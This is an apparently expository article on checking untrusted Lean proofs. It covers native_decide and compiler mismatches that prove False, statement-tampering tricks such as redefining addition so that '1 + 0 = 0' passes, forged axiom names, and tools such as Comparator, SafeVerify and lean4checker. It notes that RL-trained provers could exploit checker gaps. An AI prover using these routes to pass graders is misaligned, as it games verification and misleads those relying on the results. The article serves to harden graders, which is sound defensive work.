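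The final theorem depends only on the three standard axioms, but two of its hypotheses differ from the published version. The paper requires a sampling parameter k to be at least md, where m is the number of variables and d is the degree bound. The Lean theorem requires k to be at least 400md and greater than zero. Both changes are corrections, since the published argument needs the larger bound and the published statement fails when k and d are both zero. An axiom audit doesn't check hypotheses, and its result would be the same if one of them assumed the conclusion, so one of the original paper's authors checked the statement and the corrections by hand.

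## Proofs that trust compiled code: the dispute over native_decide

An axiom audit that permits only the three standard axioms also rejects every proof by native evaluation, in which Lean runs compiled code and accepts the result as an axiom. Lean users disagree about whether a grader should reject these proofs. The axioms in them are usually true, and some large results can't practically be proved in Lean any other way.

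### Three ways to compute one answer

A finite statement can be proved by trying every case:

```
theorem squares : ∀ n : Nat, n < 20 → n * n % 4 ≠ 2 := by decide
```

This theorem states that none of the squares 0, 1, 4, …, 361 leaves remainder 2 when divided by 4. Here `decide` evaluates a decision procedure, as it did for 2 + 2 = 4. Replacing `decide` with `decide +kernel` or `native_decide` changes which program evaluates that procedure.

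| Tactic | What does the computing | Speed | What the user has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| `decide` | The elaborator, then the kernel again when it checks the proof term | Slowest | The kernel |
| `decide +kernel` | The kernel, once | Faster, but still slow | The kernel |
| `native_decide`, also written `decide +native` | Compiled code | Often faster by several orders of magnitude | The kernel, the compiler, the runtime and any replacement code |

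With 20 cases the choice hardly matters. As the bound grows, plain `decide` usually fails first and `decide +kernel` next, because both evaluate symbolically, rewriting an expression one rule at a time. The speed estimate in the table comes from Henrik Böving, who works on Lean, in *Automated verification of native_decide*, a discussion that GasStationManager (2025) opened. Compiled code can fail too, because the standard procedure for "all n below a bound" can overflow the stack at around a million cases.

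The kernel's symbolic evaluation can be slow, and the Lean Language Reference warns that it may also get stuck on functions defined by well-founded recursion, which Lean accepts because some quantity shrinks at every call. Evaluating such a function symbolically requires evaluating the proof that the quantity shrinks. Compiled code runs without evaluating that proof.

### What compiled code adds to the trusted base

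A correct definition can return a wrong answer if there is a mistake in the compiler or in the runtime, the low-level code that manages memory and large numbers while the program runs. *Resolvent Components of Completely Normal Elements and the Morgan-Mullen Conjecture* (2026), which relies on 25 checkers run this way, also lists Lean's interpreter as another possible source of error. The interpreter runs the translated checkers and calls compiled library functions for arithmetic.

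The compiler also replaces many library functions, which have a simple definition for proofs and a faster version for running. The attributes `implemented_by` and `extern` specify these replacements without requiring a proof that the two versions agree. A third attribute, `csimp`, does require such a proof, but the proof may depend on an extra axiom.

The two versions sometimes give different answers. `Array.foldl` combines the elements of an array one by one, for example to add them up. *Array.foldl bug (can prove False with native_decide)* (cmlsharp, 2025) reported in December that the versions differed when a caller asked the function to stop past the end of the array. The definition stopped at the last element, while the compiled replacement returned the starting value without reading the array. The kernel could confirm the first answer and `native_decide` the second, and together these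 results proved False. No one had checked the replacement by proving it equal to the definition. Böving proposed a fix within an hour, and the next day GasStationManager reported that Claude Code had found inputs that crashed the repaired version.

In September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* disclosed a similar mismatch in Lean's low-level string-slicing function. It affected all stable versions up to 4.33.1, and the Lean developers fixed it in 4.34.0. An axiom audit exposes a proof built on either fault, because the proof has to use native evaluation.

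However, a submitter doesn't need to find a bug in Lean, because anyone can give their own function a replacement that returns whatever they like. Mario Carneiro, who develops a separate Lean checker called lean4lean, therefore described native evaluation as trusting "an unbounded set of extensions to the compiler" in a 2025 discussion, *ofReduceBool and all that*.

The kernel also uses a fast substitute for calculations with natural numbers, a library for large-number arithmetic called GMP. In *Type theory of lean 4*, a discussion that Cheval (2022) opened, Leonardo de Moura argued that trusting GMP is very different from trusting the compiler. GMP does a clearly specified job, has been heavily tested, and could be swapped for another library. Lean has only one compiler, which is newer and does a much more complicated job.

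### How Lean records native evaluation

Up to version 4.28, `native_decide` worked in three steps, which Kyle Miller set out in *Linter for native_decide*, a discussion that Rothgang (2025) opened:

1. The tactic defined a new constant, equal to true or false, as the result of the decision procedure.
2. It wrote a short proof that cited the axiom `Lean.ofReduceBool`. To check this proof, the kernel had to call on compiled evaluation to find the constant's value.
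3. If the value was true, the kernel accepted the proof.

The axiom states that if the compiled evaluation of `a` gives `b`, then `a` equals `b`. A companion axiom, `Lean.trustCompiler`, states only `True`. Lean's reference manual calls both statements mathematically trivial and explains that they exist to mark proofs that depend on the whole compiler.

One shared marker made audits crude, because a theorem with a thousand native computations got the same entry as a theorem with one. Since version 4.29.0 the tactic has run the computation itself and, if the answer is true, added an axiom stating that this particular computation equals true. Breitner (2026), in *Heads up*, showed the axiom list of one small theorem before and after the change:

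```
before: propext, Classical.choice, Lean.ofReduceBool, Lean.trustCompiler, Quot.sound
after:  propext, Classical.choice, Quot.sound, bv_axiomCheck._native.bv_decide.ax_1_5
```

The new name shows which theorem and tactic produced the axiom, and clicking on it in the editor leads to the line responsible. The list of axioms can get long. *Exact rational certificates and a Lean formalization of the eleven-variable Vasc inequality* (2026) reports that a single theorem depends on 1,215 native axioms in addition to the standard three.

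The Lean developers removed the old machinery in 4.35.0. A grader that bans `Lean.ofReduceBool` by name stops catching `native_decide` when it upgrades from 4.28 to 4.29, while one that permits only the standard axioms needs no change. Banning `Lean.trustCompiler` by name was unreliable even before that upgrade. According to a Lean release note, the list of axioms for a `native_decide` proof could omit that name because of the bug that made the collector skip axioms mentioned only by other axioms.

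The new axioms still don't record which replacements the compiler used. In *Trusting native_decide*, a discussion that Voss (2025) opened, Carneiro suggested banning replacements outside an approved list and tracking the axioms behind every `csimp` proof. Lean would have to do this while it compiles, because the `.olean` file contains only the compiled result.

### Why a second checker can't confirm the result

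An external checker reads statements and proof terms, but a native computation leaves no proof term to read. Under the old scheme, the checker would have needed a copy of Lean's compiler to evaluate the constant. The new scheme gives it an axiom instead, which it can only permit or reject.

The checker could in principle evaluate the computation itself by the kernel's rules, but people mostly use native evaluation because kernel evaluation is too slow. Carneiro also considered extending lean4lean to verify the compiled code, and found that Lean derives the kernel's version of a function and the compiled version separately, both from an earlier form that it doesn't store. The file therefore lacks the link that such a checker would have to verify.

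The effect of permitting an old axiom could also depend on the checker. In January 2026, James E Hanson noticed in a discussion involving Rute that Mathlib's daily check with nanoda, an external checker, permitted `Lean.trustCompiler` but not `Lean.ofReduceBool`. This was harmless in nanoda, which can't run compiled code and where the axiom proves only `True`. But Robin Arnez pointed out that in Lean itself, `Lean.ofReduceBool` could be proved from `Lean.trustCompiler`, so the same permission would have allowed native evaluation.

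### Where bv_decide stands

The tactic `bv_decide`, which Lean (2024) introduced in version 4.12.0, proves statements about bit vectors, the fixed-length strings of zeros and ones on which processors operate. Amazon's LNSym project uses it to verify cryptographic code. It works as follows:

1. It turns the goal into a circuit and then into a list of logical constraints that can all hold only if the goal is false.
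2. An external program called a SAT solver finds that no assignment meets all the constraints, and writes a certificate explaining why.
3. A checker, itself proved correct in Lean, checks the certificate. This step runs as compiled code.

The user has to trust the compiler and the replacements in Lean's core library, but not the SAT solver, because a bad certificate fails in the last step. The Lean manual calls such uses "generally trustworthy", since the trusted code is larger but "still fixed and vetted".

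Böving defended this view against Carneiro in May 2025, arguing that `bv_decide` can only reach replacements in the core library, a bounded set that people can review. Carneiro accepted that the tactic might be fine but objected that an auditor couldn't tell whether it had really run. To illustrate this, Carneiro wrote a file in which a proof of False appeared to come from `bv_decide`. The file had actually redefined the tactic and used a temporary compiler replacement that left no visible trace. The axiom list matched that of a real `bv_decide` proof, and printing the definitions revealed nothing odd.

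Carneiro also suspected that small problems didn't need compiled code. Böving replied that almost no real problems are small enough to do without it. The compiled step has to check the certificate and also rebuild the circuit to confirm that the constraints match the goal, and Böving had seen circuits ranging from hundreds to millions of nodes. Böving estimated that a kernel-only version would help perhaps 0.1% of users.

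The axioms introduced in 4.29 resolve part of Carneiro's complaint, because they distinguish `bv_decide` from other native evaluation in an honest file. AXLE uses this distinction. Its `verify_proof` rejects native axioms by default, but the `allow_bv_decide` option permits those that `bv_decide` generates. The objection still applies to malicious files, because a submitter can forge axiom names.

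### What AI provers do with it

In December 2025, GasStationManager named Aristotle, Kimina Prover and Claude Opus 4.5 as AI systems known to write proofs with `native_decide`. The firmest count is for Kimina Prover. *A more robust RL pipeline?* (GasStationManager, 2025) reports that SafeVerify flagged 11 of Kimina Prover's published miniF2F solutions that used the tactic and passed all the others.

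These uses look ordinary, with no sign of a model exploiting a disagreement between the compiler and the kernel. According to OpenAI's o3 model, one of the 11 only counted the elements of a small set. GasStationManager considers most of the uses in AI proofs benign, typically small calculations for the base cases of an argument.

### The argument for a ban

Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend that graders disallow or carefully restrict `native_decide`, because compiler bugs and replacements have produced proofs of False. Mathlib doesn't allow it. Kim Morrison wants developers of AI provers to make it "off by default".

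In 2022, de Moura made the most detailed case against the feature underlying native_decide. It was meant for users who didn't mind a large trusted base, and de Moura deeply regretted adding it, partly because the intended user never used it. De Moura argued that adversaries could exploit the compiler's many bugs and corner cases, and that developments using the feature would lose the benefit of external checkers. The worst outcome would be an important theorem that Lean accepted only because of a compiler bug.

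Carneiro disagreed that the feature was a mistake. He wanted people to accept different levels of trust for different purposes, as long as they were open about it, and thought that worrying about compiler bugs was "on the paranoid end of the spectrum". De Moura answered that this might be fair for a compiler as widely used as gcc, but not for Lean's. The mismatches found since support de Moura, although they were in library replacements, which Carneiro had identified as the weak point.

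Kevin Buzzard pointed out in the same discussion that mathematicians already accept worse evidence. The proof that every odd number above 5 is a sum of three primes uses conventional mathematics for very large numbers and a purpose-built program for the rest, and perhaps nobody except those who wrote the program ever looked at it. Ulrik Buchholtz replied that native evaluation in Lean should be far more reliable than such code.

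*count-catcher* (Fichte and Szeider, 2026), which uses Lean to certify the number of solutions to large logical formulas, provides good evidence for Buchholtz's view. An existing checker, written in C with no correctness proof, reported a wrong count on 7 of the 91 certificates Fichte and Szeider tested. Their own checker also runs as compiled code, but it has a Lean proof that its method is correct.

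This is a strong argument for mathematicians who choose and write the code themselves. It helps a grader much less, because the submitter chooses what to compile. Böving likewise says that `native_decide` should be used only when nobody else can inject code into the part whose execution is trusted, a condition that a file from an unknown AI prover doesn't meet.

A ban is also easy to enforce by checking a proof's axiom list. Searching the source text is harder because the tactic has several spellings. When Rothgang proposed a text-based check for Mathlib in May 2025, Miller noted that it would also have to catch `decide +native` and an older configuration syntax. Miller still found the text check useful for giving authors a quick explanation, with an axiom check to catch the rest.

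### Could native evaluation become safe enough?

Mirek Olšák expects that `native_decide` should eventually become trusted, because the kernel can't compete with fast evaluation in the long run. One route would be to prove the compiler correct. Böving said the Lean developers don't want this because they would have to repair the proof whenever they changed the compiler. He considered a separate, trusted engine for computation more realistic.

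In the discussion that Voss opened, Jason Rute suggested several improvements that would take less work. Lean could offer a version of `native_decide` without known exploits, so that only a real compiler bug could produce a false result. It could also offer a stronger tactic that covers the common cases with proofs the kernel can check, or speed up the kernel and prove that the changes are safe. Speeding up the kernel would require care because, as Carneiro noted, the growing list of arithmetic shortcuts in Lean's kernel had already introduced two soundness bugs.

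For now, permitting native evaluation only inside vetted tactics is a reasonable policy when the grader controls the file that calls them. If the file is untrusted, the grader would need an independent way to check that the vetted tactic produced the axiom.

### Replacing the compiled step afterwards

GasStationManager proposed a compromise called ReplaceNativeDecide. A use of `native_decide` counts as verified once someone proves the same goal in Lean without it. An agent built on Claude Code looks for replacement proofs one occurrence at a time. If other approaches fail, its instructions are to trace the computation and prove each step. The original `native_decide` proof can stay in the file because it is shorter and runs faster.

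In early tests, the agent eventually replaced every use of `native_decide` in Aristotle's solutions to the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and in a few of Kimina Prover's miniF2F solutions. But these were small calculations. Böving objected that a trace of a really large computation would be as hard for the kernel to process as the computation itself, and GasStationManager agreed that the immediate use was in checking AI proofs.

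A failed search is hard to interpret because the statement may be false or the agent may have given up too early. A grader that awards the point before a replacement proof exists is accepting native evaluation. Waiting for the replacement seems a better use of the tool, because the grader then enforces a ban on native evaluation while helping submitters comply.

### What a ban costs

Doing without `native_decide` is probably not hard for competition problems, given how readily the agent found replacements. New tactics should make it easier still. In *Proofs by computation*, Mitra (November 2025) asked for something between `decide` and `native_decide`. In *Experimental cbv and cbv_decide tactic in nightly*, Różowski (February 2026) announced tactics that evaluate more efficiently, handle well-founded recursion and need no extra axioms. For example, `cbv` proves that the 200th Fibonacci number,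 defined naively by two recursive calls, is divisible by 3, where `rfl` fails. Native evaluation would not help here, because a program that followed the definition literally would make more than 10⁴¹ calls.

Sometimes a proof needs compiled code because of how someone wrote the program. *From Rules to Nash Equilibria* (2026), a formal analysis of a trading card game, uses `native_decide` directly in 145 of its 2,627 theorems. Kernel evaluation failed or timed out because the matrix calculations use a library loop that the kernel handles badly. The paper says a rewrite would take a lot of work but is feasible. It also says that nobody has reported the kind of compiler bug that would invalidate these proofs. That may be true of its particular calculations, but the `Array.foldl` fault occurred in closely related library code.

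Mian and Siddique (2026), in *A Kernel-Certified Verification of the Erdős–Mollin–Walsh Conjecture below 10^14*, show what a large computation requires without compiled code. A number is powerful if every prime that divides it does so at least twice, as with 8 and 9. The conjecture is that no three consecutive numbers are all powerful. A single kernel check up to 10⁸ took 12.6 seconds, but one up to 10⁹ ran into memory problems and never finished, because the kernel keeps the whole expression in memory.

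Mian and Siddique got around this by splitting the range into intervals and checking each in its own process. They proved once that if the check of an interval succeeds, no candidates in it were missed. They also had to write their own square-root function, because the library's version uses well-founded recursion. Their two theorems, with bounds of 10¹² and 10¹⁴, needed 3,524 such checks and about 46 hours of processor time. The result depends only on the standard axioms. Earlier programs without formal proofs had searched up to 10²².

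That amount of work is manageable for a research project but would be a lot to require for every leaderboard entry. For some problems, even this approach looks infeasible. Fichte and Szeider proved that there are 108,776,032,459,082,956,800 Latin squares of order 8, which are 8 × 8 grids in which each of eight symbols appears once in every row and column. The proof's 737 certificates take up 7.9 terabytes, far more than the kernel can process. To reduce the risk from compiled code, they tested their checker against direct counting on more than twelve million generated and deliberately altered certificates.

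Under a ban, that theorem would count as unproved, which would be misleading. For Mathlib, Carneiro suggested keeping such results in a clearly marked folder. A leaderboard could similarly list them separately, show the native axioms, and make the code that does the computation available for review.

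## Checking that the right statement was proved

A submission can contain no placeholders, use only the standard axioms and still prove something other than the intended theorem. The submitted statement may differ from the grader's, which a program can detect quite reliably. Even if the two match, the grader's statement may not capture the intended mathematics, and it usually takes a person to notice this.

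### How "1 + 0 = 0" gets a valid proof

Rute (2025), in *A better Lean checker*, posted a two-line example. The first line tells Lean to multiply wherever a plus sign stands between two natural numbers. The second line is a theorem:

```
theorem foo : 1 + 0 = 0 := by rfl
```

Lean accepts the proof because 1 × 0 is 0. The build succeeds, and so does a replay with lean4checker, because the kernel is checking a valid proof. The axiom list looks normal. Even `#check foo`, which prints a theorem's statement, shows `1 + 0 = 0`, because Lean prints a plus sign whichever operation it stands for.

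The plus sign gets its meaning from a type class, an interface that each type can implement in its own way. One implementation is an instance. Lean's own instance for adding natural numbers has the name `instAddNat`, and Rute's replacement has the name `instNatAdd`. With the types left out, the elaborator turns the same text into two different statements:

```
ordinary file:  Eq (HAdd.hAdd [instAddNat] 1 0) 0
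Rute's file:    Eq (HAdd.hAdd [instNatAdd] 1 0) 0
```

Only the second is true. Rute said this is not a soundness bug. The missing check was a comparison with a statement the submitter could not have influenced.

Besides using instances, a submission can change what a statement means without editing its text by giving a symbol new notation or changing a definition that the theorem uses. Lean also lets a file declare variables and hypotheses once and attach them to later theorems, so a theorem can gain an extra assumption from a line far above it.

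Coercions, which convert a value from one type to another, cause honest mistakes too. In Lean, 3 − 5 is −2 in the integers but 0 in the natural numbers, where subtraction stops at zero. *ITPEval* (2026), a benchmark for translating statements between proof assistants, includes a case where a model wrote x − y = 14238 with natural-number subtraction, while the reference converted both numbers to integers first. These two versions are equivalent, because the two kinds of subtraction differ only when the natural-number result is 0. The paper is therefore wrong to call the model's version strictly weaker. If the right-hand side had been 0, the model's version would have been much easier to prove.

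### Matching the text

The simplest remedy is to compare the submitted text with the original. Jiang, He and colleagues (2025), in *FATE*, do this for a series of algebra benchmarks that runs from textbook exercises (FATE-M) through FATE-H to problems beyond PhD exams (FATE-X). Their checker works as follows:

1. It removes comments and uses Lean's keywords to split the file into headers, definitions, instances, lemmas and theorems.
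2. It rejects the file if it finds words such as `axiom`, `opaque` or `unsafe`.
3. It requires every definition, instance and lemma from the original problem to appear exactly as written, and in the same order.
4. It requires an exact match for the statement of the main theorem.
5. It runs the file in Lean and rejects any error or `sorry`.

The third step matters because 38% of the FATE-X problems need definitions that Mathlib lacks, 2.4 on average. A checker that compared only the final theorem would let a model rewrite those definitions. The models also altered given statements and imports even though the prompt told them not to, and exact matching catches these changes.

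However, the rules let a submission add its own material, since a long proof needs its own lemmas. They don't stop an added instance from changing what a later line means. A submission that placed Rute's first line above an unchanged theorem would apparently pass all five steps.

This can hardly have distorted the published scores on the harder sets, because no model solved more than three of the 100 FATE-H problems, and none solved any FATE-X problem. Provers soon got better, and in December Patel (2025) reported in *Tool to verify a solution solves the actual problem* that Claude Code had produced compiling solutions to 19 of 50 sampled FATE-H problems.

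### Accepting only a proof

A grader can also keep the statement and let the submitter supply only what follows `:=`, so the submitter has no place to put a new instance before the theorem. But the submitted text might end the proof early and start a new command. This approach also forces the submitter to fit every lemma inside one proof, which is awkward for long proofs.

Mario Carneiro suggested a cleaner version in Rute's discussion. The grader defines the statement once, under a name such as `RiemannHypothesis`, and the submitter proves a theorem in a separate file. The kernel then checks that the theorem's type is the named statement. Carneiro liked this partly because the trusted file needs no `sorry`, which a submitter might otherwise cite. Rute objected that people don't normally train models on goals in that form. The approach also gets clumsy when the submitter has to supply a definition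 as well as a proof, and Carneiro agreed that it handles universes badly.

The benchmark *lean eval* combines this separation with a full comparison. Solvers write only in their own `Submission` files. A fixed `Solution.lean` points Comparator at the submitted theorem, and `Challenge.lean` holds the trusted statement. Fixing the text of `Solution.lean` wouldn't be enough alone, because importing the submission also brings in any instances and notation it declares.

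### Comparing what the elaborator produced

The strongest remedy is to ignore the text and compare the elaborated statements. Comparator does this with the grader's challenge file and the submitter's solution file:

1. It takes each theorem that the grader listed and finds its elaborated statement in both files.
2. It collects every constant in the challenge's statement, then every constant those depend on, and so on down.
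3. It requires all of them to be the same in the solution.

Rute's example fails because the solution's statement has `instNatAdd` where the challenge has `instAddNat`. If a submitter instead edited the body of a definition and kept its name, the theorem's type would still match, but the third step would detect the change.

Henrik Böving, who wrote Comparator, explained its design in *FRO's new verifier*, a discussion that Rute (2025) opened. The comparison, the axiom check and the call to the kernel took only 176 lines of code. Joseph Myers asked about a solution that tampers with Lean's prelude, the file of basic definitions that everything else builds on. Böving answered that Comparator would detect a change to any part that the challenge used, but that a change to an unused part could in principle get through. According to the *Comparator* documentation, the comparison now always includes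 the basic declarations that the kernel treats specially.

Other graders follow much the same rule. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) and *OEIS Open* (2026) both list redefining something that the statement depends on as an attack. *FrontierMath Erdős* relies on Comparator to stop it, and *OEIS Open* relies on SafeVerify. AXLE also compares definitions, so if the grader's file defines `foo` as 5, the submission must do the same.

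### How strict the match should be

Comparator requires the two elaborated statements to be syntactically equal, with exactly the same structure and names, so it sometimes rejects honest work. Eric Wieser gave an example in *Track checking function in Pantograph* (Aniva, 2025), a discussion about another tool with a similar check. The theorem is that no pair (x, y) of natural numbers has a negative product. To handle the pair, Lean generates a small helper named after the theorem, `foo._match_1`. But if the submission first defines the set of pairs with a negative product as `bar`, Lean reuses the helper from that definition, and the theorem mentions `bar._match_1` instead.

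Pantograph, SafeVerify and Comparator all reject the file, even though the theorem's text hasn't changed and the helpers do the same thing. Leni Aniva proposed unfolding every definition that doesn't occur in both files before comparing them. Böving advised against clever tricks because they would probably "bite a trustworthy checker somewhere down the line". Böving later pointed out that a simple workaround is to keep the statement as a definition in a separate file and not edit it.

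Böving's advice seems right for a leaderboard, since an honest submitter whose file is rejected can rearrange it and try again. It does more harm in training, where a model whose correct proof is rejected gets no reward and no explanation.

A looser test would accept any statement that is logically equivalent to the original. *ITPEval* scores translations this way, using Lean's standard automation to try to derive each statement from the other. The automation misses some easy cases, such as a pair of statements that are equal by definition. Using this test to grade proofs would create a worse problem, because any two provable statements are logically equivalent, since each can be proved without using the other. With strong enough automation, a proof of 1 = 1 could be accepted as a proof of a hard theorem.

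The limited evidence suggests that provers rarely change the statement. Patel ran SafeVerify on 371 compiled, `sorry`-free solutions from three AI systems, and 332 passed. Most of the 39 rejections came from `native_decide`, which the models had not been told to avoid, and a few came from new axioms. These models were only solving problems, though, and a model trained by reinforcement learning against a checker with this gap would be much more likely to exploit it.

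### When the submitter supplies the answer

Many competition problems ask for an answer as well as a proof. Problem 2 of the 2022 International Mathematical Olympiad asks for all functions with a certain property, and the only one is f(x) = 1/x. A formal version leaves two parts to be filled in: a definition of the solution set and a proof that a function belongs to that set exactly when it has the property.

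The grader now has to let the submission fill in a definition that the challenge leaves open, which *Comparator* calls a definition hole. *Comparator* checks that the hole's name and type match, that the definition uses only permitted axioms and that the kernel accepts it. A definition can pass these checks without being a real answer. For example, a submitter could define the solution set as "all functions with the property", which would make the required theorem true by definition.

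Comparator's documentation gives another example of this problem, in which a solution must supply a proposition equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. The expected answer is either True or False, but a solution that supplies the Riemann hypothesis itself passes with a one-step proof. The documentation therefore requires an additional check, possibly by a person, for every definition hole.

*Compfiles*, a catalogue of formalised competition problems, makes that check quick. Its checker prints each supplied answer, such as `{fun x => 1 / x}` for the olympiad problem, so a person can judge that one line without reading the proof.

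Myers noted that if an answer has only one natural form, such as a numeral, the grader can put it in the challenge file used for checking and tell solvers which form to use. Comparator's strictness helps here because it rejects a complicated expression that merely equals the right number. This approach doesn't work for problems whose answers have many legitimate forms, such as problem 4 from the 2025 olympiad, or for open problems, where the grader doesn't know the answer.

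Adamczewski and Bloom avoid holes by asking for a proof or a disproof of a fixed statement. One of their problems, Hadwiger–Nelson, is to find the fewest colours needed to colour the plane so that no two points at distance 1 have the same colour. Mathematicians know that the answer is 5, 6 or 7, so the benchmark has a separate conjecture for each value, and a solver can't answer by repeating the question. *Prove2Me* (2026), a platform for collaborative formalisation, similarly accepts a proof of either the target or its negation.

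### When the submitter supplies a definition

Some tasks require the submitter to supply a definition, such as a program that meets a specification. Rute wondered how a checker could treat two theorems as the same when the definition inside them had changed from `sorry` to code. GasStationManager, who wrote SafeVerify, replied that the change is intended. The definition's type stays fixed, and the theorem about it is true or false depending on what the submitter writes.

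The checker still needs a way to determine which definitions the submitter may change. SafeVerify allows changes to any definition that depends on `sorry` in the grader's file and requires every other definition to keep its body. This can allow changes the grader didn't intend. If the grader writes a complete function `g` that calls an unfinished function `f`, then `g` also depends on `sorry`, so the submitter may rewrite it. SafeVerify's documentation suggests making `g` take `f` as an input, which removes the dependency. Comparator has the grader list the definitions that may change by name, which is harder to get wrong.

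A definition can also meet the specification but be useless. Niels Voss imagined an exercise asking for a program that returns a prime larger than its input. A student could prove that such a function exists without writing one, then use Lean's `partial` keyword to get a function of the required type that loops forever. SafeVerify rejects definitions marked `partial` or `unsafe` for this reason.

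Each submission to *SqueezeBench* (2026) tries to improve on a mathematical record, and the benchmark relies mostly on theorems about the new definition to check it. The submitter defines a function in one file and proves in another that it is valid and better than the current record. The next challenge imports the winning definition, so that file becomes trusted. Keeping the proofs in a separate file leaves less for the maintainer to trust, and the maintainer still reads each submission before accepting it.

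### When the matched statement is the wrong one

Some of the Lean code in OpenAI's October 2026 release covers less than the paper it accompanies. For example, Paper 194 presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in commutative algebra that had been open since 1960. OpenAI's repository has a Comparator challenge file for the paper, but when Kevin Buzzard looked at the file for Xena, it stated only Corollary 5.4. A successful Comparator run on that statement would leave the main theorem unchecked.

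Buzzard's counts of papers with Lean code are slightly inconsistent. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) counts 722 preprints on 372 problems, and Buzzard uses the same total. He writes that around 45% of the papers came with Lean code, which would be about 325, but later gives the number as 290, which is 40%. The higher figure may count the 38 or so papers whose code doesn't state the main theorem separately from the 290, since adding them gives 328, or 45%. This is only a guess, because he describes those 38 as part of the 290. Taken literally, his figures leave about 252 papers, 35% of the release, with Lean code that states the main theorem.

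Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, put the share with a complete Lean certificate at 42%. They appear to be counting problems, which would be about 156 of 372, so their figure can't confirm either of Buzzard's. The share may also have changed, because OpenAI promised in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* to add formalisations over time.

According to Leech and colleagues, nobody had confirmed by 10 October that the formal statements matched the original problems. A month later, Buzzard wrote that people still hadn't done the tests for many of the papers, although he had no reason to expect failures. OpenAI had withdrawn three papers, none of which had Lean code, because of a sign error. That is weak evidence in favour of the formalised papers, because three papers picked at random would all have lacked Lean code about one time in five.

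### Statements too long to read

Comparing a statement with a paper is easy when the statement is short and uses familiar definitions. Buzzard's hardest example is the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The company Axiom announced a formal proof, but its statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library called Tau Ceti. These include definitions of all the sporadic groups, which belong to no infinite family. Mathlib still lacks definitions of most of them. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked Tau Ceti's definitions carefully.

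He considers the existence of the proof by far the best evidence that the statement is right. This makes sense for many mistakes. If a wrong definition left a real simple group off the list, the theorem would be false and no valid proof could exist. But too broad a definition would let extra groups onto the list, which would make the theorem easier to prove.

An open conjecture lacks even this evidence. For example, a proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib, and there is no proof to test the statement against.

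*Checking large AI generated projects* (Rute, 2025) proposed reducing such a project to a small template with only the main theorem and the definitions it needs. A person would read the template, and a tool would then compare it with the full project. Böving warned that generating a challenge, such as this template, from an untrusted submission is "an easy trap for correctness", so the template can't be trusted until someone has read it. Rute also suggested writing test theorems for each definition, ideally ones that only the intended object could satisfy. For a sporadic group, a test might check that it has the known number of elements. An AI could prove these tests, since the reader would only need to understand their statements.

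Language models can also help with the reading. *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (2026) has one translate the Lean statement back into ordinary language without showing it the textbook. A judge then checks whether the translation implies the textbook's theorem and vice versa. The first implication is essential. If only the second fails, the Lean version is stronger than the textbook's, which is acceptable. Hiding the textbook stops the translator from copying the expected answer, but the translator could still misread a definition that has a familiar name and an unusual body.

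Software wrote the formal statements for 18 of the 68 conjectures Adamczewski and Bloom used, and Thomas Bloom, a specialist who runs the website the problems came from, reviewed each one. Benchmark designers can also choose problems that are easier to review. The preferred problems for Lean's public leaderboard mostly use existing Mathlib definitions, with perhaps a page of additional setup.

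## Re-checking proofs outside the process that built them

Comparing statements shows which theorem a submission purports to prove, but neither that comparison nor a successful build shows that the kernel accepted the proof.

A submission's metaprograms run inside the same program as the kernel, and the environment is ordinary data in that program's memory. A metaprogram can therefore add a theorem without a kernel check. Xin and colleagues reproduce the standard demonstration, in which a short metaprogram records a theorem whose statement is `False`, with kernel checking switched off. Lean then writes the fake theorem to the compiled `.olean` file alongside the real ones, and doesn't check it again when other files import it.

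The remedy is to replay the stored declarations in a fresh process. Three tools do this, each with more protection than the last.

### lean4checker: replaying the compiled files

The Lean developers released lean4checker in 2023, and it became part of Lean 4.28.0 under the name `leanchecker`. Its input is a project that someone has already built. It works as follows:

1. It starts a new process and reads the declarations and proof terms from the `.olean` files.
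2. It sends each declaration to the kernel.
3. It reports an error if the kernel rejects one.

In the demonstration above, the kernel receives the supposed proof of `False` for the first time and rejects it. With the `--fresh` option, the tool also replays everything the file imports, including Mathlib. Without it, the user can save time by telling the tool to trust some libraries.

A pass means the kernel has accepted every declaration the tool replayed. Replay is useful for honest projects too, because it catches bugs in how Lean processes proofs in parallel or handles imports, according to the Lean Language Reference. The manual recommends running lean4checker automatically as a project develops, to catch these bugs and to deter simple attacks.

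As the DeepSeek proofs showed, lean4checker can't detect a missing theorem. In a discussion Rute opened, Mario Carneiro noted that a well-formed `.olean` file could be empty. The user also has to trust that the build didn't compromise the machine and that the `.olean` files are well formed.

### SafeVerify: replaying against a reference file

GasStationManager built SafeVerify mostly from lean4checker's code and added the missing comparison. Its inputs are two compiled files: a target, which contains the grader's statements with `sorry` for each proof, and the submission. The *SafeVerify* documentation lists these steps:

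1. Replay the declarations in both files through the kernel.
2. Find each of the target's declarations in the submission, with the same name, kind and type.
3. Check that completed definitions still have the same bodies.
4. Check that the submission uses only the three standard axioms.

The comparison and the axiom audit run on the environments that replay rebuilt, so earlier tampering with the original environment can't affect them. This also makes the axiom collector more trustworthy, because Carneiro thought it reports axioms correctly for any environment that the kernel would itself construct.

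A pass means that every theorem in the target is present in the submission, with a proof that the kernel accepts.

SafeVerify replays only the submitted file, not its imports. Carneiro noticed that a submission could import a second file under the submitter's control, and SafeVerify would accept whatever that file contained without checking it. GasStationManager had designed the tool for a website where each submission is a single file added to a fixed Lean installation, so the problem didn't arise there. For larger projects, GasStationManager suggested replaying all imports except those on a trusted list. Carneiro also warned that an imported file can contain initialisation code that runs when a checker loads the file, which would let the submitter's code run inside the supposedly clean process.

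SafeVerify doesn't compile the submission either. Its documentation advises users to compile it in a sandbox, because code that runs during compilation could modify other files on the machine.

### The call for an official checker

In May 2025, a few days after the DeepSeek fault became known, Rute called for an official tool to check untrusted proofs. The usual advice was to run lean4checker and `#print axioms`, but these checks would accept the "1 + 0 = 0" theorem. SafeVerify and Rob Lewis's autograder would both do better, but neither had official support, and both might rely on Lean components with bugs.

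Rute wanted the Lean developers to maintain the new tool and publish a specification so that other people could write their own versions. Rute also wanted them to treat any wrongly accepted proof as seriously as a kernel bug, even if the kernel was not at fault, but considered occasional false rejections acceptable.

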